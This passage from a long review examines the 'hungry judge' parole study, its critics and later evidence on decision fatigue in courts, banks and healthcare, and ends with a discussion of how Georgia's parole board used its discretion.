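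The famous graph shows the success rate at each position in a session. The late positions contain few cases because many sessions ended before reaching them. A second comparison avoids this problem by setting the first three cases of a session against the last three. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier imprisonment, between 52% and 63% succeeded in the first three positions, depending on how long they had served. In the last three, the rate was much lower but not zero, at between 9% and 27%. Some of these groups had fewer than 20 cases.

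To check whether weaker cases came later, Danziger and colleagues adjusted for the severity of the offence, months served, previous imprisonments, rehabilitation plans, sex, ethnicity and the judge. They also allowed for a gradual decline over the whole day. The odds of success for the first case after lunch were still about 18 times those for the fourth and later cases in that session, which would turn a 10% chance into about 67%. After the morning snack, the first case had about three times the odds of the fourth and later cases. The results were nearly the same for parole requests alone, and leaving out any one judge didn't change them much.

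Another possible explanation was that judges have a daily quota of favourable rulings and refuse everyone once they have filled it. A quota would make judges less likely to grant a request after granting many others, but in the data, judges who had granted a larger share of the day's requests were more likely to grant the next one.

Danziger and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of ethnicity and concluded that the judges, all Jewish, treated Arab and Jewish prisoners equally, but the evidence for equal treatment is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They estimated that an Arab prisoner's odds of success were 18% lower than a Jewish prisoner's, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% lower to 11% higher. For a prisoner with an average chance of 36%, that interval runs from 11 percentage points worse to 2 points better. The severity of the offence and the time served had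 no clear effect either. Previous imprisonments lowered the chance of success and a rehabilitation plan raised it, though only about 19 prisoners had no plan.

The proposed explanation was mental depletion, the idea that each decision uses up a limited mental resource. A depleted judge would then prefer to refuse, because refusing needs the least thought and changes nothing. Refusing does seem to be less work. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average, with written verdicts averaging 90 words, compared with 5.21 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones.

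Danziger and colleagues called this explanation speculation. They hadn't measured the judges' mood or mental resources, and because the judges ate during every break, the study couldn't separate the effect of food from the effect of rest. Readers who took it as proof that hunger keeps people in prison went well beyond what the researchers claimed.

### Who goes last

A decline within sessions is evidence of arbitrariness only if early and late cases are alike. Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to think they were. The board normally heard cases in the order in which the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they couldn't follow the hearings or tell whether the judge had eaten. The judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner came in, and so couldn't plan a break around them. Prisoners' recorded traits also showed no pattern within sessions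 that could explain the result.

But a lawyer's arrival can't determine when the board hears prisoners who have no lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) concentrated on these prisoners in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, a letter to the same journal. They examined the original data and obtained 227 more decisions from 12 hearing days. They also interviewed three lawyers, a parole judge and five people who worked for the prison service or the court administration.

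The people interviewed described the order of cases differently. They said the board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break and starting on another. Within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually go last. About a third of the prisoners in the additional data had no lawyer, and they succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had one.

Together these two customs could produce both the decline and the recovery. The success rate would fall during a session as the board moved on to prisoners without lawyers. It would rise after lunch, whether or not the judges had eaten, because the board would start on a new prison and again hear prisoners with lawyers first.

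However, these success rates differ too little to explain the whole decline. Suppose the board hears eight prisoners with lawyers and then four without. The expected success rate falls 20 points, from 35% to 15%, which is about a third of the fall in the original graph. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard suspected that lawyers with several clients also present their strongest cases first, which would make the decline steeper, but this was a guess. Their additional records didn't include the order of cases, so even the claim that prisoners without lawyers go last depends on the interviews.

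The claim is believable because other courts work in a similar way. In *The “effect is too large” heuristic*, Collins recalls from a brief legal career that courts published a list of cases and then heard them in a different order. People with lawyers went first, and senior lawyers went before junior ones. No formal rule required this, but lawyers arranged it with the court orderly. Cases that only needed an adjournment also went early. If the Israeli boards had done the same with adjournments, this would have worked against the reported pattern, because adjourned cases would have counted as early refusals.

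Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also objected to counting deferrals as refusals, because a missing report can force a board to defer a case even if the judge is alert. Excluding deferrals, they found that the success rate still fell, from 75% to 42%. This 33-point fall is about half the one in the graph, so counting deferrals as refusals seems to have exaggerated the decline but not created it. Excluding them isn't clearly right either, since a tired judge might defer a difficult case instead of refusing it.

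Danziger and colleagues replied in the journal and stood by their conclusion. They said the cases weren't ordered by prison, but Chatziathanasiou points out that the team knew the applicants' prisons for only five of the 50 days. They thought too few prisoners shared a lawyer to affect the results. Their count of shared lawyers was lower than their critics' because it left out cases the defence and the prosecutor had settled.

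The most important part of the reply was a new analysis that adjusted for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. It still showed an effect of position, but Danziger and colleagues didn't report its size. With over 1,100 rulings, the effect could still be statistically significant even if the adjustment shrank the decline from 50 points to 10. A 50-point decline would be a scandal, but a 10-point decline would be comparable to the gap between strict and lenient board members in Pennsylvania.

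Adjusting for representation may also not remove all of its influence. A record of whether someone had a lawyer doesn't show how good the lawyer was, or whether the lawyer took the case because it looked easy to win. If good lawyers with strong cases tended to arrive early, position would still predict success after the adjustment.

The objections give good reason to doubt that cases heard early and late in a session were similar. But they don't show that judges would have treated similar cases the same way throughout a session, so they don't establish Chatziathanasiou's conclusion that there is no hungry-judge effect.

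### A judge who watches the clock

Position can predict success even if the cases arrive in random order and the judge never tires. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed this with a computer simulation of a judge who makes no errors but doesn't like to start a long case just before a break. The simulation had four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserve a favourable ruling.
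2. Give each case a length, averaging 7.37 minutes for favourable cases and 5.21 for the others.
3. Let the judge work through the cases in order, with a limit of 60 minutes per session.
4. If the next case would go past the limit, end the session and make that case the first one after the break.

Favourable cases are longer, so they are more likely to go past the limit. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the others. Out of 100 cases that might come next, 36 are favourable and about 4 of those fit. The other 64 are unfavourable and about 29 of those fit. So if the judge hears another case before the break, the chance that it is favourable is about 13%:

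(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

Glöckner gives the figures for five minutes. The other rows in this table follow from the same assumptions:

| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Other cases that fit | Favourable share of cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

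The favourable cases that don't fit go to the start of the next session, which raises the success rate there to about 45%. Over many sessions, the simulated success rate starts high, falls steeply and recovers after each break.

None of this changes any prisoner's outcome. Someone whose long case moves to the afternoon gets parole, as he would have in the morning. His position in the session results from the strength of his case. The decisions aren't arbitrary, but a researcher who assumed that cases were heard in random order would think they were.

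The original results fit this explanation in one respect. After both meal breaks, the first case had the largest advantage, and after lunch its advantage was far larger than the second case's. A postponed case would be heard first after the break. Fatigue would more naturally produce a gradual decline from one case to the next.

Glöckner's explanation works only if the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. Glöckner replies that a rough guess would be enough, and that the judge or the staff might make one from the amount of paperwork, the type of request or the lawyer. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that these judges made such guesses.

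The near-zero end of the curve also depends on an unrealistic assumption. In the version described so far, case lengths within each type have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, but the real figure was about 5. Glöckner chose the smaller number to avoid negative case lengths. He also ran a version with a more realistic distribution, in which a few cases are much longer than the rest, and reports a similar pattern.

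But his formula for that second version implies a much weaker decline. With five minutes left, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of the others would fit, so 28% of the cases that fit would be favourable. However little time remained, that share couldn't fall below 25%, except by chance in a small sample. Time management can easily explain a fall from about 45% to somewhere above 25%. It could explain a fall to nearly zero only if cases varied much less in length than they did in the Israeli hearings.

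Glöckner identified a second possible source of the decline. The original graph omits the last 5% of the data from each session because so few cases remained at the late positions. He tested what this would do if the judge had no foresight and stopped after the first case to go past the time limit. That last case is more likely to be long, and therefore favourable. Omitting cases from the end of each session thus removes too many favourable rulings, which makes the judge look stricter just before the break.

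In this version, the success rate fell by only about 15 points, and the decline required a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow each other. Without the trimming and that tendency, a judge with no foresight produced no decline.

Danziger and colleagues may instead have combined all 50 days and cut off the highest positions, since they wrote that they wanted to avoid positions with few cases. That wouldn't selectively remove the last case before each break, so it wouldn't create a decline by itself. Trimming the graph also can't explain the effect of position in statistical analyses that use all 1,112 rulings.

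Glöckner acknowledges that his explanation is incomplete. The real success rate started at 65%, well above the 45% in his simulation. It was also high in the first session of the day, when no cases could have been postponed from an earlier session that day. A judge is unlikely to postpone a case to another day, possibly before a different panel, just to avoid delaying a snack break. He estimates that time management and trimming could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, and suggests that the order of represented and unrepresented prisoners may explain some of the rest.

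Hearing lengths could provide a better test. If judges postpone long cases, hearings that end in refusal should be unusually short just before a break and unusually long just after it. Fatigue might also shorten late hearings, but it wouldn't explain why the first hearing after a break would be longer than the second and third. The original data include the time of each hearing, so someone with access to them could check.

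### How large is too large

Some critics argue that, however the board ordered its cases, the effect is too large for hunger or any other psychological process to have produced it. Glöckner starts with the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success at the beginning and end of a session. A 65% chance is odds of 1.86, and a 5% chance is odds of 0.053, so the ratio is about 35.

He then converts this into Cohen's d, a measure that allows comparisons between studies. It is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

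d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π = 3.56 × 0.55 ≈ 1.96

Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. Estimates of the mental depletion effect that correct for the tendency to publish positive results range from −0.10 to 0.25. A replication in 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found an effect of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus, 2017), the psychologist Daniël Lakens compares the effect to the average height difference between young men and women in the Netherlands, which is about 13 centimetres and also a d of about 2. He writes that if hunger affected people this much, society would fall into "minor chaos" every day at 11:45, nobody would schedule surgery before lunch, and driving at that hour would be illegal. He adds that many people feel sleepy after lunch, when the judges were supposedly at their best. He concludes that a psychological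 cause is impossible and that psychologists should stop citing the finding.

Collins supports treating a very large effect as a warning sign. His example is a claim that 99.98% of Austrians are organ donors because the driving licence form makes donation the default. He doubted it at once, because he would expect more than two people in 10,000 to tick the wrong box by mistake. The actual process did not involve ticking boxes on a licence form.

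The comparison with laboratory studies isn't exact. The conversion to d treats each case as having some underlying merit and measures how far the judge's threshold moved relative to the spread of merit among the cases. A small change in the judge's mood could produce a d of 2 if nearly all the cases were close calls, but that seems unlikely here, since the offences ranged from embezzlement to murder and the prisoners' records varied widely. Even so, a d of 2 in parole decisions doesn't have to mean the judge was visibly in a different state.

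Large changes in grant rates do occur in parole. By the same formula, the fall in Alabama's grant rate between 2017 and 2023 amounts to a d of about 1.5. Sorting can produce even larger differences. If a clerk put every hopeless application last, the success rate at the end of a session could drop to zero even if the judge wasn't tired.

The argument from size is therefore strong against hunger as the main cause. It doesn't count against every effect of order, and it makes explanations based on sorting more likely, because the effect sorting can produce has no natural upper limit. Lakens applies the word "impossible" only to psychological causes.

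Collins also mentions the statistician Andrew Gelman's warning that large effects in small, noisy studies are usually exaggerated. That warning applies less well to this study, because the decline is far larger than chance would produce in 1,112 rulings. The critics therefore need an explanation other than chance.

Fatigue could still have a smaller effect, and that would matter. An effect size (d) of 0.25 would lower a 65% success rate to 54%. Eleven more prisoners in every 100 would then be refused because of when the judge heard them, slightly more than the gap between Pennsylvania's strict and lenient board members. A d of 0.04 would lower the rate only to 63%. Glöckner suggests that the small effects found in depletion research would make the matter less urgent in practice, which is reasonable if d is 0.04 but not if it is 0.25.

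### Earlier grants and the next ruling

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, obtained the original data from Levav and asked whether the rulings fit the depletion theory that Danziger and his co-authors had proposed. They accepted for the sake of argument that the order of cases was random.

The theory predicts that success rates fall within a session and recover after a break, as they did. It also makes a prediction that the original study hadn't tested. If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted several requests should be more depleted than one who has refused them all, and so less likely to grant the next.

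Daljord and colleagues confirmed the decline and found the reverse of the third prediction. Each further case in a session reduced the odds of success by about 34%, while each earlier grant in the same session raised them by about 43%. Suppose that a judge starts the session with a 60% chance of granting a request. By the sixth case, their estimates imply the following:

| Grants in the first five cases | Chance of success in the sixth |
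|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 5 | 53% |

A judge who has granted every request so far is hardly stricter than at the start. If grants were more tiring than refusals, the chance of a grant would be lowest in the bottom row. The original study found the same relationship in every analysis that included earlier rulings, but used it only to reject the idea of a quota.

The pattern could arise even if no ruling influenced the next. Suppose judge A becomes strict more slowly than judge B. By the sixth case, A will usually have granted more requests and will also be more likely to grant the next one. An analysis that assumes both judges become strict at the same rate will then attribute A's higher chance of granting the next request to his earlier grants instead of to the difference between the judges.

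Daljord and colleagues therefore estimated a separate pattern for each judge. The average effect of an earlier grant fell by about half but remained positive. For two of the eight judges, earlier grants clearly made another grant more likely. For three, the estimate was negative, as the theory requires, but not distinguishable from zero. Two judges showed no clear decline and recovery, and only one arguably fit all three predictions. With so few rulings per judge, most individual results are inconclusive.

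Hunger should depend more on the time since the last meal than on the number of cases heard. So if two judges have each heard five cases, one in 20 minutes and the other in 50, the second should be hungrier and stricter. Daljord and colleagues estimated that extra minutes made no difference after accounting for the case's position. Their estimate isn't precise enough to exclude a change of around ten points over half an hour, but it doesn't support a large effect of hunger. Danziger and colleagues had found much the same, although they warned that time and position rise together and are hard to separate.

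These results count most against the theory that granting parole depletes judges more than refusing it. Judges might still tire from hearing cases, whatever they rule, and pay less attention to each prisoner. Daljord and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that it predicts little. Inattention could make a judge refuse more requests or grant more, so almost any pattern of rulings would fit.

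Non-random ordering of cases would also produce runs of similar rulings. If the board hears prisoners from one prison together, or hears those with good lawyers early, cases of similar strength will cluster. One grant would then predict another because the two cases resembled each other.

Daljord and colleagues checked indirectly for sorting by estimating the effect of position with and without the prisoners' recorded traits. The estimate hardly changed, which they take to suggest that hidden differences between prisoners may not matter much either. But the traits they could include were the offence, previous imprisonments, time served, rehabilitation plan, nationality and sex. Their analysis left out the prison and whether the prisoner had a lawyer, the two things interviewees said determined the order. They say they can't rule out a hidden factor that affected both the order and the rulings.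 Researchers have since found a similar but weaker decline in new Israeli data.

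## What later data say about hearing order

Two members of the original Israeli team, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim, later collected new files from the same parole system with Armando Meier and Stephan Meier. They analysed 804 rulings that nine judges made on 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008, though only 20 of the rulings were from 2008. Prisoners again did worse the longer the judge had gone without a break.

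Meier and colleagues write in the text that a prisoner's chance of parole is up to 20 percentage points higher if heard early, while in a footnote they write that the chance falls from 60% to around 30%. Both can be right, depending on how late in the session one looks. Before any adjustment, the chance of parole fell by 2.1 points with each later place in the session, so it was about 19 points lower for the tenth prisoner than for the first, and about 30 points lower for the fifteenth.

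Few prisoners were heard that late, since the average place was sixth. The first three prisoners in a session had a 12-point advantage over everyone else, after adjustment for the judge, the lawyer, the offence, the prisoner's record and similar factors. With the same adjustments, each later place lowered a prisoner's chances by 1.4 points.

The new decline is much smaller than the one in the 2011 study's famous graph, but the two aren't directly comparable, because that study counted deferrals as refusals and the new figures leave them out. When Weinshall-Margel and Shapard left deferrals out of the old data, the success rate fell by 33 points, close to the 30 points in the new footnote. The new files therefore support a decline of about the size they found, not a fall to almost zero.

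Chance is an unlikely explanation. Meier and colleagues shuffled the order of the cases 500 times, and the shuffled orders almost never produced a relationship as strong as the real one. Position made no detectable difference to the 196 prisoners with bad disciplinary records, who may have had little hope of parole at any hour. (Meier and colleagues write that position mattered more for prisoners who behaved worse, but their estimates show the opposite.)

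### Lawyers and the length of hearings

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had only interviews to support their claim that prisoners without lawyers go last. The new files show they were at least partly right. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than the rest, and the chance of having one fell by about 3 points with each later place in the order.

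Legal representation can't explain the whole decline, however. Prisoners with a lawyer got parole 73% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. If that 27-point gap applied throughout the session, the falling share of represented prisoners would account for about 0.8 points (0.03 × 27) of the observed 2.1-point drop in the grant rate per place. The grant rate also fell within each group, by 1.65 points per place among prisoners with lawyers and 1.25 among those without.

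Good lawyers might still get their clients heard earlier than bad ones. Meier and colleagues adjusted for how many cases each prisoner's lawyer had in the sample, and the decline hardly changed, but the number of cases doesn't necessarily reflect a lawyer's skill. The adjustment also doesn't show whether lawyers with several clients present the strongest case first, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard suspected. Researchers could test that by comparing clients of the same lawyer within a session.

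Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's suggestion that judges avoid starting a long case just before a break. If they do, late hearings should be shorter than early ones, but average length hardly changed with position. Glöckner's simulations also imply that the decline should nearly vanish without the cases next to a break. It weakened by about a third when Meier and colleagues dropped the last three cases of each session, and by about as much when they dropped the first three instead. Time planning may therefore contribute to the decline, but it probably isn't the main cause. The evidence for the remaining decline is also weaker, since the estimate without the first three cases is barely distinguishable from zero.

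### Whether late prisoners were riskier

The main purpose of the new paper was to estimate how early release affects reoffending. If hearing order is random, researchers can compare prisoners heard early with those heard late, as the Quebec and Pennsylvania studies compared the caseloads of lenient and strict board members.

After adjustment, each later place lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points and raised the chance of returning to prison by 0.89 points. Suppose that 10,000 prisoners all had their hearings one place later. About 138 fewer would get parole, and about 89 more would return to prison. If the lost paroles caused all the extra returns, then:

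effect of release on returning to prison = 0.89 / −1.38 ≈ −0.64

In other words, releasing 100 of the prisoners whose parole depended on their place in the hearing order would prevent about 64 of them from returning to prison. Meier and colleagues followed prisoners until 2012 or 2013. They suggest that Israeli prisons may be bad enough to make a longer stay harmful. Prisoners had two to three square metres of space each, and only 38% took part in any work, education or treatment programme in 2012.

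The direction of this effect is believable, but its size, 64 percentage points, is hard to accept because only 49.9% of the prisoners who served their full term returned to prison. The estimate could be right only if the prisoners whose release depended on their place in the hearing order were unusually likely to return without parole and very unlikely to return with it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points to 115, and the upper end is impossible because the difference can't exceed 100 points.

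Other studies also disagree about the effect of early release. The Israeli estimates imply that each month less in prison lowers the chance of returning by 8 percentage points, while the Georgia estimate that Meier and colleagues cite is that it raises the chance by 1.3 points. In Quebec, parole increased returns to prison for any reason but reduced new offences.

A simpler explanation is that riskier prisoners had later hearings. Judges would then refuse late applicants more often, and late applicants would return to prison more often, even if neither fatigue nor parole had any effect. Late applicants' higher rate of return to prison suggests that early release works, but it is also a reason to doubt that the hearing order was random.

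Meier and colleagues have some good answers to this. Prisoners heard early and late in a session had much the same recorded traits, except that fewer of the later ones had a lawyer. Having a lawyer was almost unrelated to returning to prison, so that difference doesn't explain the extra returns. The researchers also calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for their results.

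This calculation relies on incomplete records. Together, the recorded factors account for 46% of the variation in parole decisions but only 16% of the variation in returns to prison. The data contain nothing about behaviour for 332 of the 804 prisoners, and they omit pending charges and whatever came up at the hearing. The calculation could therefore easily miss a modest tendency to hear riskier prisoners later.

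### How independent the new evidence is

The new rulings are a useful second sample, but not a replication by a separate team. Half of the researchers also wrote the 2011 paper, and the cases come from the same parole system and possibly some of the same judges. Outside checks of the original study were very productive, but outsiders can't check the new work because Meier and colleagues had to promise the courts not to share the data.

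The 804 rulings are about a third of the 2,360 cases that Meier and colleagues collected. They left out deferrals, 454 cases that weren't new parole requests, and 91 that the lawyer and the prosecutor had settled beforehand. They also dropped cases with missing information, a sentence of over eight years, or a recorded verdict that conflicted with the date the prisoner left.

These exclusions don't seem to have created the decline. Excluding the deferrals is the most worrying, because they became more common later in the session. But when Meier and colleagues put 214 of them back and counted them as refusals, the decline steepened from 1.4 to 1.6 points per place. Including the long sentences made the decline slightly weaker.

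The order of hearings is a bigger problem. Danziger and colleagues wrote that it usually depended on when the lawyers arrived, but officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set it at random.

The resulting order wasn't random, whatever the prison service intended. A random order would have put prisoners with and without lawyers early about equally often, but the gap between them was 17 points, more than four times its standard error. The gap fits better with the order that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees described, which went prison by prison with unrepresented prisoners last. Meier and colleagues' results changed little when they adjusted for the prison, but they knew the prison in only some of the cases.

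Part of the courts administration now sets the order of hearings. If it chooses that order at random and records it, a new study could avoid most of this dispute.

### American courts

Pretrial release decisions are a good place to look for the same effect, because American judges make many of them in a day. At an arraignment, a defendant's first court appearance after arrest, the judge can release the defendant unconditionally or set bail, money the defendant must put up to go free. In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) studied 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in one large American city from 2010 to 2015. Only about 7% of the defendants who needed bail could pay it at the hearing, so the judge's decision usually determined whether the defendant went to jail.

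This court avoids some of the problems with the Israeli data. The schedule fixes lunch at 1pm and dinner at 9:15pm, so judges can't choose a convenient moment to stop. Defendants generally appear in the order they were arrested, because the law requires an arraignment within 24 hours.

The release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9am and 11am, but the mix of defendants and charges also changed during the morning. After adjusting for criminal record, charge, type of lawyer, judge and other factors, Shroff and Vamvourellis found a decline of only about 6 points between 10am and 1pm. They found a similar decline before dinner, and none in the sessions after lunch and after dinner. A change in the cases can easily look like fatigue among judges, even in a court that doesn't deliberately sort its cases.

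Release rates also didn't recover after meals. In the half-hour after lunch, the rate was 0.5 percentage points higher than in the half-hour before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points lower to 3 points higher. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because the cases just before and just after lunch were very similar. Any effect of hunger in this court was therefore probably small. The comparison around dinner had the same result, but it is weaker evidence because some judges seem to have worked through dinner.

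Shroff and Vamvourellis looked at 39,157 cases and found that judges didn't agree with prosecutors more often as a session went on. They checked this because a tired judge might do whatever the prosecutor asks instead of routinely refusing release.

Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, found a larger decline in traffic court records from Arkansas's most populous county for 2019 and 2020. One of the court's judges, Vic Fleming, told researchers that he usually gets through 75 cases before noon on a Wednesday. Court staff said that the order of cases was random, and the researchers saw no pattern when they watched a session, except that the court let school pupils go first.

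All else being equal, the dismissal rate at arraignments fell by about 3 percentage points an hour, from around 30% at the start of a session to under 18% at the end. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion states the opposite, apparently by mistake.) Neither fines nor dismissals at trial changed with the time of the hearing.

Hemrajani and Hobert expected an effect only at arraignments, which took a median of about a minute in the session they watched, while a trial takes an hour or two. The difference fits the idea that fatigue matters most when judges decide quickly and the stakes are low. But the sample included about 14,700 charges at arraignments and only 1,793 at trials, so a smaller effect at trials would be hard to detect. The results could also come from judges who weren't tired but thought they had dismissed enough charges for the morning.

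Parole hearings are somewhere between the two. They took about six minutes in the 2011 study, but the stakes are much higher than in traffic court. The Arkansas result is therefore a reason to expect fatigue to have some effect on parole decisions, though perhaps a smaller one.

*Tired Judges?* (Torres and Williams, 2022) used courtroom observations of 284 bail hearings before two judges in New Jersey. As sessions went on, one judge engaged less with defendants, and the amount of bail changed for both. Shroff and Vamvourellis note that the judges didn't depart from prosecutors' recommendations any more or less often. With so few hearings and judges, this is only weak evidence of fatigue, but it suggests that a judge's attention may fade before the decisions change.

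Order can also have the opposite effect. Meier and colleagues cite research by Plonsky and colleagues, who found that asylum judges deciding up to five cases a day were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants.

### Judges who fast

Ramadan is a more direct test of whether hunger makes judges harsh, because observant Muslims eat and drink nothing from dawn to sunset for a month. The length of each day's fast depends on latitude and on when Ramadan falls in the solar year. Mehmood, Seror and Chen used these differences to study roughly half a million cases before 10,000 judges in Pakistan and India, where courts assign cases to judges at random.

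Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was longer. Higher courts reversed fewer of their decisions, and the researchers found no increase in reoffending, so the extra leniency doesn't look like carelessness.

Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction*, reran the analysis and found no coding errors. Each extra hour of fasting raised acquittals by about 10% in relative terms, so a judge who would otherwise acquit 20 defendants in 100 would acquit about 22. In the Pakistani data, the result held under changes to the control variables and under a simpler adjustment for differences between districts.

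The fasting effect was no longer statistically significant when Wu recalculated the standard errors to allow for similarities among decisions made in the same month. Judges in the same place fast for the same number of hours on a given day, so thousands of rulings from one Ramadan may provide little more evidence about fasting than a few would. Wu still calls the finding robust, but this seems too generous because the data cover far fewer Ramadans than cases.

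Even if the effect is real, it may not come from hunger. Ramadan is also a time of prayer and charity, and Mehmood and colleagues attribute the leniency to the intensity of the ritual. Still, if hunger were enough to make judges refuse almost everyone, it would be surprising for them to become more lenient as the fast gets longer.

### Fatigue outside the courts

Only two of the 23 articles in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* are about courts. Data from other workplaces can help show how much a long day usually affects decisions, and some of those workplaces also record whether the decisions turned out well.

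Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers at a bank. The applicants wanted easier terms on loans they were struggling to repay, and the officers approved 40% of the requests. For a typical request, the chance of approval was 36% before 11am and about 4 percentage points lower between noon and 2pm. It recovered by 3pm and dropped again after 5pm.

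The depletion theory predicts this pattern, but the effect was much smaller than in the 2011 study. The bank recorded when officers entered their decisions but not when they took breaks, so attributing the recovery to lunch is a guess. Which officer read a request also affected the decision much more than the time of day did.

Baer and Schnall estimate that the bank would have collected another $509,023 that month if officers had approved requests all day as readily as they did in the early morning. The estimate assumes that approving a request makes repayment more likely, and that the bank's recorded risk factors capture the relevant differences between customers. If officers noticed other warning signs, some of the extra refusals may have been correct.

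Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no effect of fatigue on medical judgments by staff at a national telephone advice service. They also criticise most of the earlier evidence, because researchers usually looked for patterns in old data without publishing an analysis plan in advance. Without a plan, researchers can define fatigue in many ways and may be tempted to report the definition that shows an effect. The criticism applies to studies of courts as well, since a researcher can measure fatigue by cases, minutes or sessions, and can include deferrals or leave them out.

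The table gives effects in percentage points or as changes in rates, except for the Ramadan study, where the 10% is a relative increase.

| Setting | Sample | Size of effect | Reversal after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli parole (Meier and colleagues) | 804 rulings | About 60% to 30% in the raw data, or "up to 20" points in the text; first three cases 12 points ahead after adjustment | Implied, because the count of cases restarts at each break |
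| American arraignments (Shroff and Vamvourellis) | 96,318 decisions | About 6 points lower before lunch and before dinner; no decline in later sessions | No |
| Arkansas traffic court (Hemrajani and Hobert) | About 14,700 charges at arraignments and 1,793 at trials | Dismissals from about 30% to under 18% at arraignments; no effect at trials | Not tested directly |
| New Jersey bail hearings (Torres and Williams) | 284 hearings | Bail amounts changed; one judge engaged less | Sample too small to tell |
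| Criminal courts in Pakistan and India (Mehmood and colleagues) | About 500,000 cases | About 10% more acquittals per extra hour of fasting | Not applicable, since judges don't eat until sunset |
| Bank loan requests (Baer and Schnall) | 26,501 decisions | About 4 points lower around midday | Yes, by mid-afternoon |
| Telephone medical advice (Andersson and colleagues) | Large-scale records from a national service | None found | No decline to reverse |

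## Whether fixed rules or algorithms decide better than boards

A parole board whose decisions vary with the member or the time of day may still decide better than a fixed rule or an algorithm. To find out, researchers have to measure whether boards use their discretion to hold dangerous people longer, and what happens when boards lose it. Evidence from Georgia mostly favours boards, but evidence from New York counts heavily against them.

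### What Georgia's board did with its discretion

Kuziemko, in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, makes the best empirical case for discretion, using the records of Georgia's state prisons. In her model, keeping someone in prison costs about the same every month, while the harm he would do if free falls over time. The best time to release him is when the two are equal, so riskier people should serve longer. A single fixed term would release risky people too early and keep safe ones too long. A board can do better only if risk does fall with time in prison and the board can tell who is risky.

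To test whether risk falls, Kuziemko used the board's guidelines, which Georgia officials call the grid. The grid gives a new prisoner between 1 and 20 points for things like age and past record, and more points mean lower risk. It treats 8 points or fewer as high risk and 9 to 13 as medium risk. Prisoners with 8 points hardly differed from those with 9, but they typically served over three months longer.

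People with 9 points returned to prison more often than people with 8, although they should have returned slightly less often if the difference in time served had no effect. In a sample of about 17,400 prisoners, Kuziemko estimates that each extra month inside lowered the chance of returning within three years by 1.3 percentage points. The cut-off between medium and low risk had less influence on time served, and the estimate there is about half as large and compatible with no effect.

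It is harder to test whether a board recognises risk, because prisoners normally leave when the board says they should. If the board holds a dangerous man until he is as safe as the others it releases, his long stay will look pointless. Kuziemko therefore needed prisoners whose release dates the board hadn't chosen.

In March 1981, Georgia's governor ordered the prisons to free several hundred beds for people from overcrowded local jails. Officials listed non-violent prisoners by the release dates the parole board had already set, and on a single day released those whose dates fell within about the next year. Some people left a few days early and others many months early. Kuziemko studied 519 of those released, who had served 13 months on average.

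Her model predicts how often they should have returned to prison. Let R be a prisoner's risk on arrival, b the amount by which it falls each month, and C the risk at which release becomes worthwhile:

risk after serving s months = R − b × s

A board that judges perfectly will recommend m months, where R − b × m = C. That means R = C + b × m, so the risk of someone who leaves after s months is:

C + b × (m − s)

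Among people who served the same time, the rate of return should rise with each extra month the board had recommended. Among people with the same recommendation, it should fall by the same amount with each extra month served. The results fit this closely, as the rate of return within three years rose by 3.7 percentage points with each extra month recommended and fell by 3.4 with each extra month served.

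The board seems to have added to what the trial judge knew. The length of the original sentence barely predicted who would return to prison once Kuziemko controlled for the board's recommendation. The recommendation also kept about three quarters of its predictive power after she adjusted for the offence, age, previous imprisonments and employment. This counts against Reitz's claim that boards can't predict offending better than the sentencing judge.

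The Georgia finding doesn't show that the board knew things no formula could use. Georgia hadn't yet started recording discipline and completed programmes, so the board may have relied on conduct reports that a statistical tool could also use. The sample is also small and excludes violent offenders. The same pattern would appear if a surprise release did more harm the earlier it came, for example because people with distant release dates hadn't arranged a job or a place to live.

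Kuziemko also tests boards' decisions on later and more varied cases. If a board takes age, record and similar facts into account when it sets a release date, those facts should predict little about who reoffends afterwards. They predicted less when the board could choose the date freely than when the law forced it to hold someone for at least a third of the sentence or release him at the end. But they still predicted something, so the board wasn't using all the information it had.

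### What happened when Georgia removed the hope of parole

From 1998, people convicted of certain offences in Georgia, mostly assault and robbery, had to serve at least 90% of their sentences. The average prisoner in this group had already been serving nearly that much, so the group's time inside rose by only about two months relative to other prisoners. The change mainly hurt people who might have earned an early release. Before it, a quarter of the group served 75% of their sentences or less, and a tenth served 50% or less.

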